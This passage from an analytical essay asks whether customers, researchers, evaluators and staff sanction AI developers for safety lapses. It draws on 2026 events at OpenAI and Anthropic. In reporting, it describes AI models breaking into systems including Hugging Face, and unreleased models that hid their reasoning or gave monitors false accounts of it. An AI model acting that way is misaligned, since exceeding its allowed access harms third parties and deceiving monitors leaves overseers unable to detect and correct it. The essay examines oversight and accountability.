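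QuitGPT had advantages that a campaign over the break-ins would have lacked. The news was easy to understand, and a well-known rival had just refused what OpenAI accepted. The break-ins were technical, their details emerged over months, and they involved both of the companies that customers would most likely switch between. If consumers react more to political choices than to safety lapses, these differences may explain why better than a lack of concern about safety does.

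A fair test would compare similar lapses by two providers, one whose rivals had clean records and one whose rivals did not. If dependence protects providers, customers should leave the first provider much more often than the second, and consumers should leave sooner than businesses with complex systems.

When customers leave a provider, most of the money seems to stay in the industry. Many people who deleted ChatGPT in March apparently moved to Claude, according to Sensor Tower. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports that Claude had about 75% more paying American consumers in June than in January. TechRadar cites estimates that people spent 36 billion hours in AI apps in the first half of 2026, more than double the total in the first half of 2025. But new users may account for much of Claude's growth. A study of app downloads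 from 2023 to 2025, summarised by the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, found that major launches tended to enlarge the market and took little from rivals.

Losing customers to a competitor is still a sanction for an individual provider, and it could give that provider a strong incentive to take more care than the competitor does. It does much less to discourage a practice that all providers share.

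## Whether researchers and staff censure AI developers

Researchers can punish a provider more easily than most businesses can. They can criticise it in public, turn down its money or refuse to work for it. But many of them want things from a provider that ordinary customers don't get, such as grants, free computing time, early access to models, jobs for their students, and permission to run tests that the terms of use forbid.

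A provider can save money by withholding these favours. Suppose a university laboratory pays a provider $50,000 a year for its models and gets another $200,000 worth of computing time free. If the laboratory's director condemns the provider over a break-in, the provider will probably keep selling to the laboratory because it wants the $50,000, but it could end the free computing. A critic can easily believe that a provider won't renew a grant, whereas a threat to stop supplying a whole government is hard to believe. Dependence might therefore do more to soften researchers' criticism than to reduce a regulator's fine.

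### Industry money in research

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, published before ChatGPT's release, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared big technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They argued that both industries used research money to look socially responsible, influence universities' decisions and scientists' choice of questions, and find sympathetic academics. The comparison explains how money could buy goodwill, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

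Later studies counted researchers' ties to industry. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a conflict of interest in one in three peer-reviewed papers on natural language processing, and a disproportionate number of these papers appeared at leading conferences. The study doesn't treat such a conflict as a problem in itself. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten top AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Industry-funded papers increasingly cited one another and cited fewer papers without industry funding. If funded researchers also pay less attention to outsiders' criticism, complaints about a provider may not reach the scientists it listens to most.

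The closest evidence on milder criticism comes from research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of such research in top journals had ties to industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and that authors had not disclosed most of these ties. Undisclosed ties were also common among the reviewers and editors who judged the papers. Research with industry ties tended to focus on topics other than the effects of platform-wide features, for which a company can presumably be blamed most easily.

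The funding may not have changed what anyone studies. Suppose 50 researchers study platform-wide features and 50 study the habits of individual users, and a company funds 20 of those who study habits. None of the funded papers will cover platform-wide features, even though no researcher switched topics. The company would still benefit, because research with industry ties gets more attention from other academics, policymakers and the news, according to the same study.

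None of these studies appears to test whether researchers excuse a lapse by a company they depend on. Such a test could use the similar break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within ten days of each other in 2026. Someone could find researchers who receive money or computing time from only one of the companies and compare what they wrote about each company. Hidden ties would make this harder. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that an article on AI policy didn't disclose the business affiliations of five of its 17 authors. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research.

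### Tests that need the developer's permission

People who test models for dangerous behaviour depend on developers more directly. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) warned that researchers who break a company's terms of use while looking for flaws can lose their accounts or face legal action. It asked companies to promise not to suspend or take legal action against people who tested models in good faith and followed established rules for reporting security flaws. It also objected to companies being the only judges of good faith, as they were under Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time.

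The proposal doesn't seem to have produced a general right to test. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a related protection, an exemption for generative AI research from the law against bypassing digital locks. Two years later, access still depended largely on what each company allowed. Benton (2026) was still asking for companies to submit to independent assessments in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*.

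Even an evaluator with permission has a reason to soften its criticism. Suppose it expects to test a developer's next five models, and publishing one harsh finding would add a 20% chance of losing access to all of them. By publishing, it would lose one future test on average, so an evaluator that cares only about safety might still soften the wording. In the GCC High case, firms that Microsoft had hired to assess its product reportedly shared their doubts with the government's reviewers privately.

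But a report that nobody trusts is of little use to a developer. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Evaluators who need a developer's permission can therefore still publish their findings, though OpenAI chose the investigator and decided how much METR could see.

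Government institutes have more bargaining power because developers want good relations with governments, but many of their tests are voluntary too. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the US government's AI testing institute examine models before release. By April 2026 the institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was evaluating the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the Pentagon* (2026). The European Union's AI Office depends less on goodwill because, since August, it has been able to demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses.

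### Public criticism of Google and OpenAI

Researchers have sometimes given up a company's money in protest. In March 2021 FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, suspended Google's sponsorship after Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's research on AI ethics, lost their jobs there. Google said that Gebru had resigned. The protest was about the treatment of researchers, not a safety lapse. The conference could also look for another sponsor, which is easier than replacing a model that years of experiments rely on.

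In July 2026, three days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted several critics who demanded information from the company. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, wanted far more detail and more openness about how companies use AI internally. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works for a competitor, asked for a transcript and whether the main agent had known about the hacking. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, posted 13 points for OpenAI to address.

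That same day, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no release date. It may have planned one anyway, and fifteen attorneys general soon asked for its records too. Still, the researchers' demand was probably easier to meet because it was specific and did not require OpenAI to withdraw a product.

Toner and Schulman had both left OpenAI, so neither needed its approval to keep a job. That fits the idea that independence makes criticism easier, but a reporter looking for informed critics would naturally call former insiders anyway. Their criticism also can't show how many researchers with OpenAI grants kept quiet, or why.

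### Staff who spoke out

Employees depend on a provider for their income and often for work they enjoy. Some have criticised their employers anyway, though many did so as they left. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment research, complained about the company's priorities when he left in 2024, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of very advanced AI.

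Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI. He called both companies irresponsible, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would be as careful.

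Two people who still worked at Anthropic then publicly supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Both have much to lose by angering their employer, so their statements are evidence against the simple theory that dependence keeps people quiet. But Anthropic presents itself as the company most concerned about these dangers, and it is less risky for an employee to repeat a warning that the chief executive has also given.

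David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned about a month later after three and a half years at the company. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he argued that OpenAI fixes problems only after they appear, which guarantees regular failures, and that these failures are getting bigger, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

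OpenAI had dismissed three other members of its safety staff days earlier. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The accounts of why they lost their jobs conflict, as Forlini (2026) explains in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, but never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR.
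- Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, said that OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and had failed to remove it when she asked.
- Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.
- OpenAI said that it had found a pattern of misconduct in how they handled information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

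OpenAI hasn't published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Colleagues who can't tell either may say less, even if the company had good grounds. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or limiting what auditors could see. Either step could impair detection even after the personal dispute ended.

Many people now criticise their employers anonymously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports interviews with more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that were very hard to control in internal tests and sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees thought executives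 no longer understood how serious the risks were. The sources may have wanted anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, or because of ordinary duties of confidentiality.

### Researchers who defended a rival

The Next Web reports that 37 researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a brief supporting Anthropic in 2026, when it challenged its Pentagon blacklisting in court. Anthropic competes with both companies, and its exclusion could bring them more business.

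They had no obvious need for Claude, so dependence is a poor explanation. They may have agreed with Anthropic's restrictions, or wanted their own employers to be free to refuse similar demands. Some may also have hoped to work at Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware work, went further and resigned over the company's Pentagon deal because she thought surveillance and autonomous weapons needed more deliberation.

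Anthropic's offence in this case was refusing a contract term, and the brief doesn't show how the same researchers would judge a break-in by Claude. But given the brief, professional rivalry alone is unlikely to lead them to condemn one. The same sympathy between colleagues could make them slow to criticise a lapse at any company where their friends face the same technical problems.

### Whether safety researchers should leave

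On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, urged people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argues that their work there isn't slowing a dangerous race, partly because safety research conflicts with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to release. He says he once played down colleagues' warnings, believing what he "needed to believe" to keep doing work he loved.

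That admission closely matches Emerson's idea that people change their values to make dependence less painful. But it is one person's memory of his own motives, and Bengio has a stake in the argument because he founded LawZero, a non-profit developing AI meant to be safe by design, and wants people to join it or similar organisations.

Bengio accepts that there are good reasons to stay. Employees have far more computing power than outsiders and can see models that outsiders can't. They may notice a dangerous fault early or persuade managers to delay a release. Hirschman's account of exit and voice adds another reason. If the most worried employees leave, the complaints inside the company will come from people who worry less.

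How much influence researchers and staff have is disputed. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to a team that would work on controlling very advanced AI. The team received only about 1% to 2%, according to Tech Brew's summary of reporting by *The New Yorker*. The case shows that managers can keep safety staff without giving them many resources, although a different company or a team with firmer guarantees might do better.

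Benton describes another common reason to stay, the fear that a less conscientious person would take the job. But this argument also weakens the case for staying, because a researcher whose replacement would do the work 90% as well contributes only the remaining 10%, apart from any influence over colleagues. The provider would lose just as little if that researcher left, so a resignation by someone who is easy to replace hurts it mainly through publicity. Nolan notes that such resignations have become fairly common.

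A researcher who leaves an AI company can speak more freely but no longer sees what is happening inside. Benton tried to avoid this choice by moving from Anthropic to METR. He thinks the public won't demand restraint while nobody outside the companies can see what their most advanced models do. An evaluator can provide some of that information, but it needs access. METR's investigation depended on people such as Korbak being willing and allowed to talk to it. If every safety-minded employee took Bengio's advice, evaluators might have nobody inside the companies to talk to.

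Staying at an AI developer seems most defensible for someone who can point to decisions they have changed, or who works with outside auditors. It is harder to defend for someone whose research mainly helps the company sell its next model. Many people probably can't tell which group they are in, and those who enjoy the work have a reason to believe they are in the first.

### What criticism has changed

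Developers have responded to criticism by disclosing more and temporarily reducing training. By September, both OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause some training while they investigated their models' break-ins. Nolan attributes these steps partly to growing concern, including a July letter from more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asking for tools to slow automated AI development. But OpenAI also told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

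Other decisions are harder to credit to critics. OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's safety tests, but it did so before Robinson's essay appeared. OpenAI has since adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Both companies were also facing federal subpoenas and preparing to go public, so they had several reasons to look careful.

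In October, Bengio, fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and about 400 other scientists signed a letter asking for an international regulator and for AI breaches to be made public, according to Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. Unlike a boycott of one company, rules that bind every developer would address the whole race that Coxon and Benton object to.

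The companies' leaders have made themselves hard to stigmatise by agreeing with much of the criticism. Bengio says that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave speeches very similar to his own at the United Nations Security Council. Devers and colleagues theorise that observers condemn an organisation when they decide that its values oppose their own. That is harder to believe of an executive who shares their fears. Bengio instead judges the executives by how fast they keep building.

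Some employees want to stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only inside the companies. This would protect the public from misuse of those models, but as Anthropic told Mills, a model isn't safe just because it stays internal. The models that attacked Hugging Face included one that OpenAI had never released. Outside researchers could study unreleased models only with the developer's permission, so they would have even more reason to stay on good terms with it.
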